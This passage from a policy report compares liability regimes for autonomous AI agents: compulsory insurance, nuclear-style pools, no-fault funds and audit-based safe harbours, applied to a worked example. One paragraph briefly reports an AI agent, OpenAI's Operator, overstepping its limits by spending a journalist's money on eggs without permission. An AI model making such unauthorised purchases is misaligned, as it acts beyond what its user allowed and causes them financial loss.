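The prospectus also covers more ordinary claims, such as lawsuits that customers and users could bring against Anthropic over what rogue agents do, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that the company doubts whether the liability caps in its contracts are "enforceable or adequate" for such claims. Anthropic considers it unsettled whether an agent's actions count as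 a product or a service, and when an agent can bind the organisation that uses it.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has also taken on some of its customers' risks through uncapped indemnities, and that its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That settlement was many times larger than all the losses in the worked case combined, so a developer of this size could compensate those victims if a court held it liable.

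Lawyers draft these warnings broadly, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk they knew about. The warnings are therefore poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence of what the company could foresee, which could count against it in a negligence claim.

### Compulsory insurance

Many countries require drivers to carry insurance so that the people they injure can collect compensation. A similar rule for agents would make operators or developers buy cover, and they would probably pass the cost on to their customers. Weil now favours insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an event announcement by Harvard College (2026).

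If the operator in the worked case had to carry 30 million euros of cover, its victims could collect in full. The operator would also have a reason to buy the safeguards if they reduced its premium by anything close to 450,000 euros a year. But an insurer that cannot tell a safe operator from a dangerous one will charge both the same price, which removes that incentive. Liability insurance pays only what the operator legally owes, so under ordinary negligence law the ticket sellers would probably still receive nothing.

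Legislators and regulators have often set insurance minimums too low. California's minimum for drivers stayed at 15,000 dollars per injured person from 1967 until the end of 2024. Canada's transport regulator had accepted the railway's 25 million dollars of cover before the Lac-Mégantic disaster, and the country now requires up to 1 billion for the most dangerous freight. Some people also ignore the requirement. About one American driver in seven has no insurance, and an operator selling agents from abroad might not buy any. European countries deal with uninsured drivers through a shared fund, which insured drivers pay for through their premiums.

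### Nuclear-style pools and caps

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets up layers of compensation for nuclear accidents. Insurers pay the first 500 million dollars or so. If that is not enough, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about 166 million dollars per reactor, which brings the total to roughly 16 billion. The companies' liability ends there, and Congress decides whether taxpayers should provide more.

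*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI models be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences" up to a cap, and that victims not be able to sue anyone else. Making one company responsible reduces litigation, and a cap lets insurers know the most they could lose.

Reactor owners have a reason to watch one another, because each may have to pay for another's accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects their plants. The cap on liability weakens that reason, because no owner pays for harm above it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* argues that bankruptcy would limit what a company pays even without a cap. This argument is good for a small company but weaker for a developer that could pay far more than the cap.

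The American pool has never had to collect its second layer, because Three Mile Island cost insurers only about 71 million dollars. Japanese law required 120 billion yen of cover for a plant like Fukushima and did not cap the operator's liability. Compensation after the 2011 disaster has exceeded 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times the required cover, and the government had to finance the payments.

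An AI pool would have fewer members than the nuclear one, so the failure of one developer would leave a larger shortfall. The pool would also need a clear definition of a critical occurrence. The 30 million euros of losses in the worked case would probably be too small to qualify.

A government can also insure the part of a risk that private insurers refuse. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* recommends this over Weil's punitive damages, provided the government charges each developer according to its risk. Governments have found that hard to do. The US terrorism insurance programme charges insurers nothing in advance, and the US flood insurance programme charged so little that Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017.

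### Compensation funds and safe harbours

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with no-fault compensation and with immunity for companies that accept outside audits.

A no-fault fund pays victims whether or not anyone was to blame. For example, an American fund for vaccine injuries is financed by a tax of 75 cents on each dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A levy on AI agent subscriptions could similarly pay for losses too small for a lawsuit. Haykel describes one such loss, in which Operator, an early OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. But if every company pays the same levy, a careless one gains nothing by improving, so the levy would have to rise with a company's record of harm.

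Funds also depend on continued political support. Congress let the taxes that financed the Superfund, which cleans up toxic waste, expire in 1995. The money they had raised ran out within about eight years, and general taxpayers paid more of the cost until Congress brought the taxes back.

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions, such as undergoing audits and publishing safety information. The company pays for the audits, but victims bear their own losses unless a fund compensates them. Companies might be more open about faults if disclosure could not lead to a lawsuit, but they would have less reason to take precautions the auditor does not check.

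The auditor may not check carefully either. TRUSTe, an American company, sold privacy seals to websites and promised to review each site every year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of those reviews, and TRUSTe settled for $200,000. An auditor paid by companies that want immunity has a similar conflict of interest.

### The worked case

The table compares how these arrangements would work after the faulty update. It assumes that the law would otherwise make the operator liable for all 30 million euros and that premiums reflect risk. In the pool, 50 operators each promise up to 400,000 euros on top of the operator's 5 million euros of insurance, and liability is capped at the total of 25 million euros. The fund charges a flat levy, replaces lawsuits and compensates people but not businesses. The safe harbour gives full immunity to operators that buy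 the safeguards.

| Arrangement | Victims receive (euros) | What the safeguards save the operator each year (euros) | Worth 200,000 a year to the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing assets and insurance | 8 million | 120,000 | No |
| Compulsory cover of 30 million | 30 million | 450,000 | Yes |
| Pool capped at 25 million | 25 million | 81,000 | No, unless the other members insist |
| Fund with a flat levy | 8.5 million | 0 | No |
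| Safe harbour | Nothing, if the operator qualifies | 160,000 | No |

The safe harbour fails here because the operator has so little to lose. Immunity saves it an expected 160,000 euros a year, less than the safeguards cost. If the operator also had to carry 30 million euros of insurance cover, immunity would be worth 600,000 euros a year and it would buy the safeguards. But the victims would still receive nothing if the failure happened anyway.

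Compulsory insurance gives the best result in this example, provided an insurer will sell it and the operator's customers will pay enough to cover the premium.
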